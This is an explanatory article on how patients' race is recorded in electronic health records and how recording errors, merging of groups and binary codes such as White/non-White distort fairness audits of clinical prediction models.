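# Binary race coding in electronic health records and the errors it causes in algorithmic fairness audits

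## How a patient's race becomes a variable in a fairness audit

A fairness audit of a clinical model compares its performance across groups of patients. Such models estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will have some outcome within a set time, and clinicians use the estimate to decide whom to test, treat or monitor. Good average performance can hide poor performance in one group. In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known American case, in which a model for predicting patients' future health needs used health care costs as a stand-in for need. Costs also reflect unequal access to care, so the model underestimated the needs of Black patients compared with those of White patients.

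To run the comparison, an auditor has to know which group each patient belongs to. In the United States, auditors often group patients by race or ethnicity, usually taken from the electronic health record, where a hospital keeps its patients' diagnoses, test results and personal details. Whether race should be an input to a clinical formula is a separate question. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) links one formula that used race, a kidney-function equation, to late diagnosis in Black patients.

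### What self-report measures

Race and ethnicity are social classifications. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (Hudson, van Staden and colleagues, 2026) describes race as a construct that sorts people into a hierarchy, and ethnicity as a term for people who share a national or regional background, a culture and a history. Both vary by time and place. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the categories for federal data, calls them "socio-political constructs" in its current standard (OMB, 2024) and says it does not define them biologically or genetically.

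That standard has a single question with seven minimum categories: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African, which was added in 2024. The 1997 standard it replaced, on which American hospitals modeled their records, has five race categories and a separate question about Hispanic origin. Federal agencies have until March 2029 to convert their existing data collections, and OMB (2026) postponed the deadline for their action plans to March 2027, so auditors will keep encountering the 1997 categories for some time.

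No laboratory test can determine a person's social category, so the usual reference standard is self-reported race, meaning the race or ethnicity that a patient gives when asked, or that a parent gives for a child. OMB prefers self-report wherever possible and lists three fallbacks: an answer from someone who knows the person, a match to an existing record, and an observer's judgment. Sohn, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, treated self-report as "accurate by definition". Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, used parents' answers as their standard but held that no absolute standard can exist, and noted that a different parent might have filled in the form differently.

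When OMB asked for comments, some members of the public argued for recording race by observation because an observer's judgment measures how others perceive a person, which may be what matters in a study of discrimination. This argument has some merit for an audit of a model that learned from clinicians' decisions. But the race field in a health record seldom holds the treating clinician's perception. It holds whatever a clerk, a form or an earlier record supplied, so it is a poor measure of perceived race too.

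The race a person reports can also change over time. Hudson and colleagues cite an analysis of five surveys that asked the same American adults about their race several years apart. About 4% of those who first identified as White or as Black later gave a different answer, compared with 12% of Asian respondents, 20% of Hispanic respondents and 52% of people who had reported mixed race. A person's answer can also change when they move to another country, because countries define the categories differently.

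The wording of the question also affects how people report their race. In the 2020 census, which asked about Hispanic origin and race separately, 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic or Latino either gave no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race". In a Census Bureau test, 90.8% of Armenian respondents chose White when the form had no Middle Eastern or North African box, compared with 79.0% when it had one. When testers added a note that respondents could report more than one group, fewer of them did. An auditor who treats self-reported race as the truth is relying on an answer that could have been different on another form or another day.

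### From the registration desk to the audit table

Suppose a patient would say, if asked, that she is Black and Korean. Her race is first recorded at a registration desk, or at home if the hospital lets patients enter their own details online. At the desk, the clerk may ask her or may guess. Freed and colleagues, who studied three children's health systems in Michigan, write that staff who are uncomfortable with the question may enter their "best assessment" of the child. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) describes clerks who go by surname or appearance. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs health care for veterans, normally recorded race by observation until 2003.

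A guess can produce a recording error, meaning that the recorded race (the value in the record, regardless of who entered it or how) differs from the patient's self-reported race. If nobody asks the patient, the field may also be left empty. One hospital executive in *Responses of Massachusetts hospitals to a state mandate* recalled that some patients declined to answer and others said "American" whatever their background. According to the review *Potential harms associated with routine collection of patient sociodemographic information*, some patients report lying about their race if they believe that the answer will affect their treatment. Comparing the record with a second self-report will not reveal a false answer if the patient repeats it.

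If the clerk asks and the patient gives both answers, what gets recorded depends on the record system's fields and code list. The three Michigan systems offered 17, 6 and 49 options for race. The two longer lists include Korean, but on the six-option list the nearest entry is Asian, so the detail is lost even if the clerk makes no mistake. Some systems cannot store two races. Others can, but the option goes unused. In a system that allows several selections, *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* found multiracial patients who were not recorded as multiracial, and it suggests that some clerks may not know about the feature.

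Straus, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Demographic Data to Improve Confidence in Equity Analytics*, traced these fields through Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio. One of the hospital's reporting tools displays only the first race entered, while another displays up to five. If the clerk entered Black first, the hypothetical patient would appear as Black in the first tool and as Black and Asian in the second. In April 2020 the hospital also cut its ethnicity codes to Hispanic and non-Hispanic and blanked every other stored value, so patients who had given other answers had missing data until somebody asked them again.

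An auditor who works with more than one hospital usually receives an extract in which software has translated each hospital's codes into a common set. This mapping can introduce errors even when the hospital recorded a patient's answer correctly. The standard code list for American health records has almost 900 race subcategories, each of which should map to one of the five federal race categories of 1997. Cook, Espinoza and colleagues (2022), in *Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity*, examined the mapping in a national COVID-19 database with 6.5 million patients from 56 institutions. They found 18,885 patients under "Black", a category separate from the standard "Black or African American", so a researcher who queried one would miss patients in the other. Some Korean patients were not grouped under "Asian". The contributing hospitals had used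 119 different codes for multiracial patients. One hospital had recorded "Hispanic or Latino" in the race field for 2,533 patients, who were labeled only as "non-White" in the database.

Race data can also go missing when it moves between systems. *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data* describes an arthritis registry in which the one center that sent its data electronically had the highest share of missing race data, because nobody had mapped the race field in its health record to the registry's.

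The analyst then recodes the extract into the audit's groups and has to decide how to classify a patient who gave two answers, in this case Asian and Black. Sohn and colleagues compared four rules. One assigns her to the smallest group she named, which among veterans is Asian. Two others use the largest group and the largest group other than White, and both would make her Black. The fourth counts her as half of each. OMB also accepts a tabulation that counts her once under each heading, so the percentages add up to more than 100. None of these rules is wrong, but they produce different groups. The choice hardly affected the totals for White and African American veterans. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, the smallest-group rule raised the count from 7,173 to 11,093, while the largest-group rule left it unchanged.

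Small groups also tend to disappear during recoding. *Using the Electronic Medical Record to Examine Racial and Ethnic Differences* used trained staff to ask patients about their race, but then put its 65 Native American patients in an "Other/Unknown" category with everyone whose race was missing. Many audits go further and use binary coding, which reduces race and ethnicity to two values such as White and non-White. OMB advises agencies that must combine categories to list the combined groups in the label instead of using "other".

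The audit ends with a table that has a row for each racial group. Unless the record shows how staff obtained each value, a reader cannot tell whether the patient reported their race or a clerk guessed it. The Department of Veterans Affairs addressed this in 2003 by storing race and method of collection in one code.

### What the audit computes

Most clinical models produce a probability, and the hospital sets a threshold above which it acts. The model "flags" patients above that threshold. An auditor compares these predictions with what happened to the patients. Here are invented figures for one group of 1,000 people.

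| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Does not have it | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients with the condition whom the model misses: 50 / 200 = 25%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags: 80 / 800 = 10%.
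- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 150 / 230 = 65%.
- The selection rate is the share of all patients whom the model flags: 230 / 1,000 = 23%.

The auditor repeats the calculation for a second group and subtracts one rate from the other. If the second group's FNR is 35%, the gap is 10 percentage points, and the model misses a larger share of that group's sick patients.

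A model can have identical error rates in two groups but different positive predictive values if the condition is more common in one group. If the FNR stays at 25% and the FPR at 10%, but only 100 of the 1,000 patients have the condition, the model flags 75 patients correctly and 90 wrongly, and its positive predictive value drops from 65% to 45%.

All four figures depend on the threshold, but two other common measures use the model's probabilities directly. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely estimated risk matches actual risk. Of the patients to whom the model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should have the condition. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.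 For example, if a model halved every probability in one group, the ranking of patients within that group and its AUROC would stay the same. But the estimates would be far too low, and under a common threshold the model would miss more of that group's sick patients.

Matos and colleagues found 62 fairness metrics in 41 papers, and 47 of those metrics compare predictions with outcomes in one of these ways. These comparisons are only as reliable as the outcome data. If an auditor had checked the cost-based model against patients' costs, the audit would have repeated the model's mistake. The selection rate is calculated without outcome data, so it cannot show whether the model flagged the right people.

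### A second table, for the race label

None of those measures tests whether the group label is correct. To check the label, an auditor needs some patients with both a recorded and a self-reported race, and a table comparing the two. Freed and colleagues published counts that can be used to build one. The figures below are for Black children at one of their health systems, which had 1,537 children in total. A child whose parent chose several races counts as Black if Black was among them.

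| | Parent reported Black | Parent did not report Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as Black | 188 | 5 | 193 |
| Not recorded as Black | 77 | 1,267 | 1,344 |
| Total | 265 | 1,272 | 1,537 |

Label sensitivity is the share of a group's members recorded as members, here 188 / 265 = 71%. Label specificity is the share of non-members recorded as non-members, 1,267 / 1,272 = 99.6%. Label predictive value is the share of patients recorded in the group who truly belong to it, 188 / 193 = 97%. Epidemiologists use these terms for diagnostic tests, but here they describe the race label, not the clinical model.

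In this hospital system, a child recorded as "Black" is almost certainly Black by the parent's account, but that label is missing for 77 Black children, more than a quarter of the total. Of these, 38 are recorded as "other", 16 as White and 1 as American Indian or Pacific Islander, and 22 have no recorded race. An audit that drops patients without a recorded race would lose those 22, and the label's sensitivity among the remaining Black children would be 188 / 243, or 77%. The 16 recorded as White would count toward the model's results for White children.

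A race label can have high specificity but a low predictive value when the group is small. In Sohn and colleagues' data on about 966,000 veterans, the label "American Indian or Alaska Native" had a specificity of 99.9%. Only about 0.1% of veterans outside the group had the label, but these 1,172 people outnumbered the 1,100 who were labeled correctly, so the label's predictive value was only 48%.

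### Recording error and merging

The hypothetical patient's row in the audit may not match her answer for two reasons. The first is recording error, as when a clerk enters White and she ends up in the wrong row. The second is merging, which means putting several groups under one label. Merging can happen even when every patient's record is correct, as when the record correctly says Black and Korean but the analyst files her under non-White. Replacing a granular group such as Korean with a coarse group such as Asian is also merging.

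The label measures above detect only recording error, and merging groups can improve their results without making any record more accurate. Sohn and colleagues found that observed and self-reported race agreed for 95.2% of veterans when they used four groups: White, African American, Hispanic and other. With only two groups, African American and everyone else, agreement rose to 97.8%, because thousands of the disagreements were between White and Hispanic, which were now in the same group. When the two groups were White and everyone else, those disagreements still counted, and agreement was only 95.7%.

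The two problems also need different repairs. If the Michigan system asked every family again and recorded each answer faithfully, it could find most of the 77 Black children whom its label misses, but it would still record a Korean child as "Asian" because it has only six options.

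## Which binary codes auditors use, and why

Most binary audits use one of three codes. The Black/White code compares Black patients with White patients and drops everyone else. The White/non-White and Black/non-Black codes keep everyone with a known race, but they merge all patients outside the named group into one category.

### Where a patient ends up under each code

The table follows four patients through the three codes.

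| Patient's record | Black/White | White/non-White | Black/non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Dropped | Non-White | Non-Black |
| Hispanic, no race given | Dropped | Non-White or unknown | Non-Black or unknown |
| Black and White | Either group, both or neither | Either group, both or neither | Either group, both or neither |
| Race unknown | Dropped | Dropped, or non-White by default | Dropped, or non-Black by default |

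One code groups the Chinese patient with Black patients, and another groups her with White patients. Her care and the model's prediction are the same in both audits, but her result counts toward a different group when each audit measures the gap.

How the Hispanic patient is coded depends on whether the analyst combines the record's race and ethnicity fields. If so, "Hispanic" counts as a recorded race, and the patient is coded as non-White or non-Black, depending on the code. If the analyst uses only the race field, the patient has no recorded race and is counted as unknown.

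Auditors have no agreed rule for classifying patients who are both Black and White. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) lists three justifiable options: leave such people out, count them in both groups, or count them only in the historically marginalized group. The last option matches the rule used above for the Michigan children. It also gives much the same result as the "one-drop rule", the American principle that any Black ancestry made a person Black. An auditor may still have a good reason to use it, since someone who discriminates against Black patients will probably also discriminate against those with one White parent.

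Binary coding can accidentally assign patients of unknown race to a racial group. The registration records in *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, which covered nine hospitals, have five named groups plus "other" and "unable to obtain or unknown race". Abdu and colleagues quote a fairness paper by Friedler and colleagues that set the privileged group to 1 and "all other values to be 0". An analyst who applied that rule to the hospitals' records, with White as the privileged group, would code patients of unknown race as non-White.

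The choice of binary code can greatly change which groups an audit compares. In *Quantifying device type and handedness biases*, Tumpa, Zawad and colleagues (2025) tested an online screening tool for Parkinson's disease. Their breakdown by race lists 185 White participants, 39 Black, 20 American Indian or Alaska Native, 4 Pacific Islander and 2 Asian. They used a White/non-White code, which compares 185 people with a group of 65 that is 60% Black. A Black/White code would have dropped the 26 people who are neither. A Black/non-Black code would have compared 39 people with a group of 211 that is 88% White.

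### How common binary codes are

Abdu and colleagues read 60 papers that mentioned race and appeared between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Of these, 24 defined specific racial categories:

| Code | Papers |
|---|---|
| Black/White | 11 |
| White/non-White | 3 |
| Black/non-Black | 2 |
| More than two groups | 8 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

The counts add up to more than 24 because some papers used several codes, so at most 16 of the 24 used a binary code. The eight papers with more than two groups used nine different sets of categories. Only three of the 24 papers reported how they classified multiracial people. One had a "mixed" group, one put them under "other" and one excluded them.

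Four papers switched between codes. One reported some results for seven categories, some for five and some for Black and White only, without explaining the changes. Abdu and colleagues warn that this freedom allows an author to pick categories that happen to show parity. They do not accuse any of the papers of this, but a reader could not detect it in a paper that gives no reason for its categories.

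*(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research* (Chien, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 139 papers from FAccT and a second conference from 2018 to 2022. The two most common ways of coding race were Black/White and African-American/non-African-American. About 90% of the papers did not define the labels they used for race, gender, age or other attributes, and most did not say whether the labels were self-reported or assigned by an observer. The two reviews cover some of the same papers, so they are not independent evidence.

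Both reviews describe fairness research in general, and the most common subject in Chien and colleagues' sample was finance. A comparable count for audits of health record data is hard to find. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that 261 of 467 papers examined race or ethnicity, but it tallied medical fields, types of data and fairness methods, not racial codes. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* covered 45 articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, none of which evaluated a fairness metric.

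Clinical examples are easy to find. Soltan and Washington (2024), in *Challenges in Reducing Bias Using Post-Processing Fairness for Breast Cancer Stage Classification*, trained models to tell advanced breast cancer from no cancer in biopsy images, and compared White patients with everyone else. All the models were more accurate for White patients; one was 71% accurate for White patients and 55% for non-White patients. But the test set had only 32 White and 9 non-White patients. With a larger set of biopsies and three categories of cancer stage, the researchers found no consistent gap, although those models performed poorly for everyone.

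Washington is also an author of the Parkinson's study, so these two cases are weaker evidence of general practice than two unrelated ones would be. In that study, 33 of the 39 Black participants had or suspected they had the disease, compared with 51 of the 185 White participants. The model at first scored higher for non-White participants on a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. Tumpa and colleagues attributed this to having few non-White participants without Parkinson's. When they enlarged that group by resampling, which repeats data from the same people, the difference was no longer significant.

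Binary codes also appear in health-record research. *Preparing for the bedside* describes a model that predicts postpartum depression and was being prepared for use in a health system. The model's fairness evaluation compared White with non-White patients. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* summarizes a study by Gregory and colleagues in which models that inferred patients' social circumstances from their records performed worse for "non-White and Hispanic patients" than for White patients. That wording doesn't make clear which group includes White Hispanic patients.

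### The reasons auditors give

Most authors give no reason for their categories. In Abdu and colleagues' sample, only 9 of the 24 papers with specific categories gave one. The reasons fall into a few types, some better than others.

**Software and mathematics.** Some fairness algorithms accept only two groups, which is why Friedler and colleagues reduced race to White and not White. Many standard formulas also assume two groups. For example, "disparate impact", one of the measures in the Parkinson's study, divides the unprivileged group's selection rate by the privileged group's. These limits matter to someone who wants to repair a model with a particular algorithm, but they hardly matter for an audit, because an auditor can calculate the false negative rate for one group at a time. Five groups give ten pairs, or four comparisons if the auditor compares every other group with a single reference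 group. The auditor can also report the largest difference between any two groups, as *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did for accuracy.

**Small samples.** Soltan and Washington say they merged all non-White patients because no group other than White was large enough. They list this as a major limitation and call it a "chicken-and-egg problem", since a better analysis would need more patients from the underrepresented groups. Merging did not solve the problem, because the combined group still had only nine patients in the test set for advanced cancer. Even when merging produces a large enough group, the more precise estimate is an average across the combined group and may not be accurate for any group within it.

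An auditor can instead report small groups separately and show how uncertain each figure is. *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data* did this for four groups:

| Group | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic Black | 0.92 | 0.84–0.99 |
| Non-Hispanic Asian | 0.75 | 0.63–0.87 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 0.74 | 0.69–0.78 |
| Hispanic | 0.71 | 0.62–0.80 |

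The wide interval for Asian patients shows that the model might perform well or poorly for them. A White/non-White code would have combined the groups with the highest and lowest AUROC. The model also underestimated the risk of depression for Black patients and overestimated it for Asian patients, so a single non-White figure would have mixed errors in opposite directions.

**Inherited categories.** Auditors often use data that somebody else collected. Two thirds of the papers in Liu and colleagues' review used only public datasets, whose users cannot ask patients for more detail. This may explain why an audit has no Korean group, but it seldom explains a binary code, because most health records hold more than two values for race. Exceptions include the patients labeled only as "non-White" in the COVID-19 database described earlier.

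The best-known dispute in algorithmic fairness shows the difference between inheriting categories and choosing them. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend, treated Black and White defendants differently. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that the data had six values: Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other. ProPublica therefore chose to focus on two of them. But its journalists inherited each defendant's classification, and one of them told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned it.

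Poor data can be a better reason to use a simple code. Abdu and colleagues quote a paper in which Lum and colleagues chose their categories after checking which ones were applied most consistently in the court records. The veterans' data described in the previous section would support a similar argument for Black/non-Black, since observed and self-reported race agreed more often under that code than under one with four groups. But an auditor who makes this argument has to check the records first, and gains consistency by losing any information about the individual groups that were merged.

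Four papers in Abdu and colleagues' sample justified their categories by pointing to earlier work. Using the same code as an earlier study makes results easier to compare only if the groups have similar members. The "non-White" group in the Parkinson's study is mostly Black and American Indian, with two Asian participants. In a hospital that serves a large Asian population, the group would have a different makeup, which alone could account for a difference between the two audits. If an auditor publishes counts for each separate group, readers can combine them to match an older study, which they can't do in reverse with a single non-White figure.

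Abdu and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 papers described race in terms of legal protection, often referring to the "protected classes" of American anti-discrimination law. That law prohibits discrimination by race, color and national origin, among other things, but gives auditors no reason to use only two racial groups. None of these papers used the exact set of categories from the US census.

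Some auditors borrow the four-fifths rule from employment law. Under this rule, a model passes if the ratio between two groups' rates of favorable predictions is between about 0.80 and 1.25. The test compares two groups at a time, but an auditor can repeat it for other pairs. The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study by Lucas and colleagues that did so with data on 112,077 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer. Four models that predicted hospital readmission passed when Black patients were compared with White patients. They failed only for patients recorded as "Other", who made up less than 6% of the total and may have included people whose race was recorded incorrectly. It is hard to know what that failure means for any particular patient, but a Black/White code would have hidden it.

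### Whether a binary contrast is a mistake

Researchers disagree about whether binary coding is an error in itself. A Black/White contrast is defensible when it matches the audit's question. If an auditor suspects that a model has learned from a history of worse care for Black patients, comparing Black and White patients tests this directly. Adding Asian patients to either group would change the question. Abdu and colleagues, who criticize the field for not explaining its categories, accept that Black and White are especially relevant in the United States because of its history of anti-Black racism. They also say that differences between studies need not be a problem if each uses the groups that matter in its setting.

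Chien and colleagues are more critical, arguing that the Black/White code treats an American way of thinking about race as universal and leaves out Hispanic, Asian and Indigenous people. They say researchers who use it often wrongly assume that their findings and any fixes will apply to the omitted groups. They also note that both labels cover very different people. "Black" can include recent African immigrants as well as African Americans. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of people of Middle Eastern and North African descent, whom American data have usually counted as White although many do not see themselves that way. A Black/White audit that counts them as White will not show whether a model works badly for them.

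These are strong objections to drawing broad conclusions from a Black/White audit, but weaker objections to the comparison itself. Finding that a model misses more sick Black patients than sick White patients is useful even if the audit omits Asian patients. But finding no gap between Black and White patients would not justify reporting that the model is fair with respect to race.

Hanna and colleagues make the more basic objection that fairness research treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, like height, when it is better understood as a relationship between groups that institutions create and maintain. Standard fairness formulas also treat the groups as interchangeable. A formula that requires equal error rates gives the same result if the labels "Black" and "White" are swapped, although the two groups have very different histories.

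They add that race has several dimensions, and that the right one to use depends on the outcome being studied. Drawing on work by the sociologist Wendy Roth, they suggest that the box a person ticks on a form may suit a study of disease rates, while the race that others perceive may suit a study of discrimination or how health services treat people. Adding more categories of self-reported race would not measure perceived race.

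This criticism applies to a variable with seven categories as much as to one with two, so it does not settle the dispute over binary codes. Hanna and colleagues still support reporting a model's performance separately for each racial group, and they ask researchers to explain their categories and, if possible, collect more than one measure of race. They reject a proposal by Benthall and Haynes to replace racial categories with "race-like" groups that an algorithm would derive from patterns such as residential segregation. They reply that race affects people's lives even if it is a social invention, and that replacing it with something else evades the problem.

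White/non-White is the hardest of the three codes to defend, because "non-White" names no particular group. As Mickel points out, the experiences of Asian and Black people in the United States differ greatly. *Preparing for the bedside* justifies the code by citing earlier research that found women of color often face greater barriers to postpartum depression care than White women do. That finding is a good reason to suspect that a model might serve women of color worse, but it does not show that Black, Hispanic and Asian women face the same barriers, or that the model makes the same errors for each group. An auditor can only find out by examining each group separately.

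## How often recorded race is wrong, missing or late

An auditor who reports every group separately still relies on the race field to sort patients into those groups. Researchers check the field by comparing it with what patients or their parents report. Published disagreement rates range from a few percent to more than half of patients, partly because hospitals differ and partly because researchers define a match differently.

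### What counts as a match

Freed and colleagues surveyed the parents of 4,333 children at clinics and emergency departments in three Michigan health systems. In each system, the survey form listed the same options as the system's records. The researchers first counted a match only if the record held exactly the options the parent had ticked. By that standard, 41% to 78% of records matched, depending on the system.

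They then relaxed the definition twice. First, they assigned each multiracial child a single race, choosing Black if it was listed, so a child whose parent ticked Black and White now matched a record with only Black. Then they merged the detailed options into five or six coarse groups, so a Korean child recorded as Chinese also matched. These changes raised the range to 79–88%, the figures that lead press reports such as Healio's *Up to 1 in 5 children have the wrong race listed* (2024). Both ranges are correct. The higher one suits an audit that uses coarse groups and the same rule for multiracial children, but it is a poor guide to how well the records identify Korean or multiracial children.

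The "1 in 5" in the headline also combines wrong entries with empty ones. It comes from the system with six race options, where 326 of 1,537 records did not match. Of those, 149 had no race recorded, and in another 28 the parent had not given one. The other 149 conflicted with the parent's answer, which is 11% of the 1,357 children with a race from both sources.

Longer lists of options make an exact match harder, but the data from Freed and colleagues do not show that they put more children in the wrong coarse group. After the researchers merged the options, the system with six had the lowest match rate (79%) and the one with 17 had the highest (88%). Freed and colleagues nevertheless conclude that longer lists lead to more errors.

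Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, used open questions instead of a list. They surveyed the caregivers of 561 patients at a Kansas City children's hospital and its clinics, and reported four measures of accuracy. Overall concordance is the share of patients whose record matched the survey, with "multiracial" as the single value for anyone with more than one identity. It was 76.8% according to the paper's results section and 74.6% according to its abstract. Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance: it is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. It was 0.72, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The other two measures were label sensitivity and label specificity:

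| Group in the survey | Label sensitivity | Label specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Black only | 97.6% | 95.9% |
| Black and another identity | 54.8% | 99.0% |
| Hispanic only | 94.0% | 89.2% |
| Hispanic and another identity | 33.3% | 97.9% |
| White only | 95.7% | 91.4% |
| White and another identity | 33.0% | 97.2% |

A kappa of 0.72 is "good" agreement by a common rule of thumb, but the records failed to identify two thirds of the children who were White or Hispanic along with something else. Part of this difference between the records and the survey arose because the surveyors asked caregivers for any other words they would use for the child's heritage, which prompted some to add identities that nobody had asked about at registration.

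Adult records have a similar weakness. *Accuracy of race, ethnicity, and language preference in an electronic health record* (Klinger, Carlini and colleagues, 2015) compared the records of 569 smokers at 13 primary care clinics with the patients' own reports. The sample came from a program for minority and low-income smokers, so it does not represent patients in general. *Race, language preferences inaccurately recorded in EHR, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 19.6% of the patients said they were Hispanic but only 16.6% were recorded as Hispanic. Hudson and colleagues report that the label "Black" had a sensitivity of 70.9% and a specificity of 98.8%, while "Hispanic" had a sensitivity of 83.8% and a specificity of 99.8%. About one Hispanic patient in six therefore lacked the "Hispanic" label, though nearly everyone who had it was Hispanic.

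### Who is misrecorded most

Multiracial patients have the worst records in almost every study. Gutman, Lion and colleagues (2023), in *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity*, surveyed 206 parents in a pediatric emergency department in Florida. They required an exact match and counted an empty field as an error. The record was wrong for 56 children (27%), but the errors were very uneven:

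| Parent's report | Children | Record wrong |
|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | 104 | 8 (8%) |
| Black, not Hispanic | 54 | 4 (7%) |
| Multiracial, not Hispanic | 15 | 15 (100%) |
| Hispanic | 31 | 27 (87%) |

The parents of sixteen of the Hispanic children chose Hispanic and no other category. The hospital's software also required a race, so these children's records could not match their parents' answers, whatever the staff entered. The records of multiracial children were more clearly wrong. Of the nine who were Black and White, the hospital had recorded three as Black, three as White, one as "other", and two with no race. A White/non-White audit would therefore put children with the same background in opposite groups.

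Fifteen children are a small sample, but other studies agree. In *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, which surveyed 117 inpatients in New York State, race was wrong for 13% of patients overall and for all eight multiracial patients. (Cowden and colleagues cite this study as having 117 multiracial patients, but that was the size of the whole sample.)

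In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the records of 5.86 million American primary care patients to answers from the census or a Census Bureau survey. One person answers for a whole household, so the answers are not always self-reports. Race did not match for 8.0% of the 4.72 million patients who had it recorded in both sources. Mismatch rates were low for White, Black and Asian patients, and high for American Indians and Alaska Natives, and for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Of the 127,160 people listed as multiracial in at least one source, only 640 were listed as multiracial in both.

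In most of the multiracial mismatches, the one race in the health record was among those the household had reported. Counting these partial matches as matches lowers the overall mismatch rate to 5.4%. Ouyang and colleagues also compared people's answers to the 2020 census with their answers to a Census Bureau survey from 2019 to 2022, and 5.1% differed. Even perfect record-keeping would therefore not eliminate mismatches.

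Records can also overcount a small group. In *Racial Misclassification of American Indian and Alaska Native People*, Rusk, Chamberlain and colleagues (2025) found 1,271 residents of Olmsted County, Minnesota, with at least one record of American Indian or Alaska Native race. They judged that 225 of them (17.7%) did not belong to the group. Of these, 25 had reported immigrating from outside North America, and 200 needed interpreters, mainly for languages of the Indian subcontinent and Southeast Asia. Many of these errors probably came from confusing "Indian" with "American Indian."

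The researchers had also excluded 148 people for lack of data, so the 225 mislabeled people were 20% of those who remained. In any given year, 39% to 47% of the people confirmed as Indigenous smoked, compared with 8% to 23% of the mislabeled people. Leaving the mislabeled people in the sample would have made smoking among Indigenous residents look several percentage points less common than it was. The researchers reviewed records without asking the patients, so some of their judgments may be wrong. They also could not find Indigenous residents whose records never mentioned that they were Indigenous.

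Other researchers check whether a patient's records agree with each other. *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity* (Salhi, Macy and colleagues, 2024) used data from 42 Michigan hospitals on patients with at least two emergency visits to the same hospital or health system. Recorded race or ethnicity differed between visits for 1.7% of 403,587 adults and 7.0% of 121,839 children. These percentages are not error rates, because they miss wrong entries that staff never revisit and include changes that may be corrections.

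The paper's figures for individual groups are easy to misread. Children first recorded as Black made up 25.8% of all children whose record changed, partly because the sample included so many Black children. The press release, University of Michigan's *Same ER. Same patient. Different visit. Different race and ethnicity?*, presents this as the share of Black patients whose record changed, and attributes it to adults. The paper's counts give the actual rates:

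| First recorded as | Share of all changed records in that age group | Share of this group whose record changed |
|---|---|---|
| Black, children | 25.8% | 5% |
| Other, children | 38.7% | 22% |
| White, adults | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Multiracial, adults | 17.7% | 38% |
| Other, adults | 22.7% | 15% |

*Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording* examined the primary care records of 25 million patients in England. Of the patients with a recorded ethnicity, 3.1% had at least one entry that conflicted with their latest one. The rate was 1.1% for patients whose latest entry was White and 32.2% for those whose latest entry was Mixed.

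### How the errors get into the record

Earlier quality checks at Cowden and colleagues' hospital had found that some staff guessed patients' race instead of asking. Guesses are much more accurate for some groups than for others. Among the veterans Sohn and colleagues studied, observers correctly identified 97.6% of White patients and 94.0% of African American patients, but only 26.6% to 83.0% of patients in each of the other groups.

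Forms and software can also limit a patient's record to one race. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, 125,350 patients had one race in the health record but several in the Census Bureau's data. About 86% of them came from practices with more than 1,000 patients and no multiracial records, which suggests that those practices had no way to enter two races. Ten of the 1,290 practices also accounted for 28% of the Hispanic patients recorded as non-Hispanic. Software that accepts several races is not enough to prevent errors, since staff at the Florida hospital misrecorded every multiracial child even though their system allowed it.

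Staff sometimes record one parent's race as the child's. *Health plan administrative records versus birth certificate records* found that, among multiracial children whose race the health plan had recorded incorrectly, 56.2% had only their mother's race recorded and 17.5% only their father's. Gutman and colleagues found errors for 79% of children whose race or ethnicity differed from that of the parent present, compared with 18% of other children. This difference is consistent with staff recording the parent's race but does not prove it, because many children who differ from a parent are multiracial, and multiracial children's records are often wrong for other reasons.

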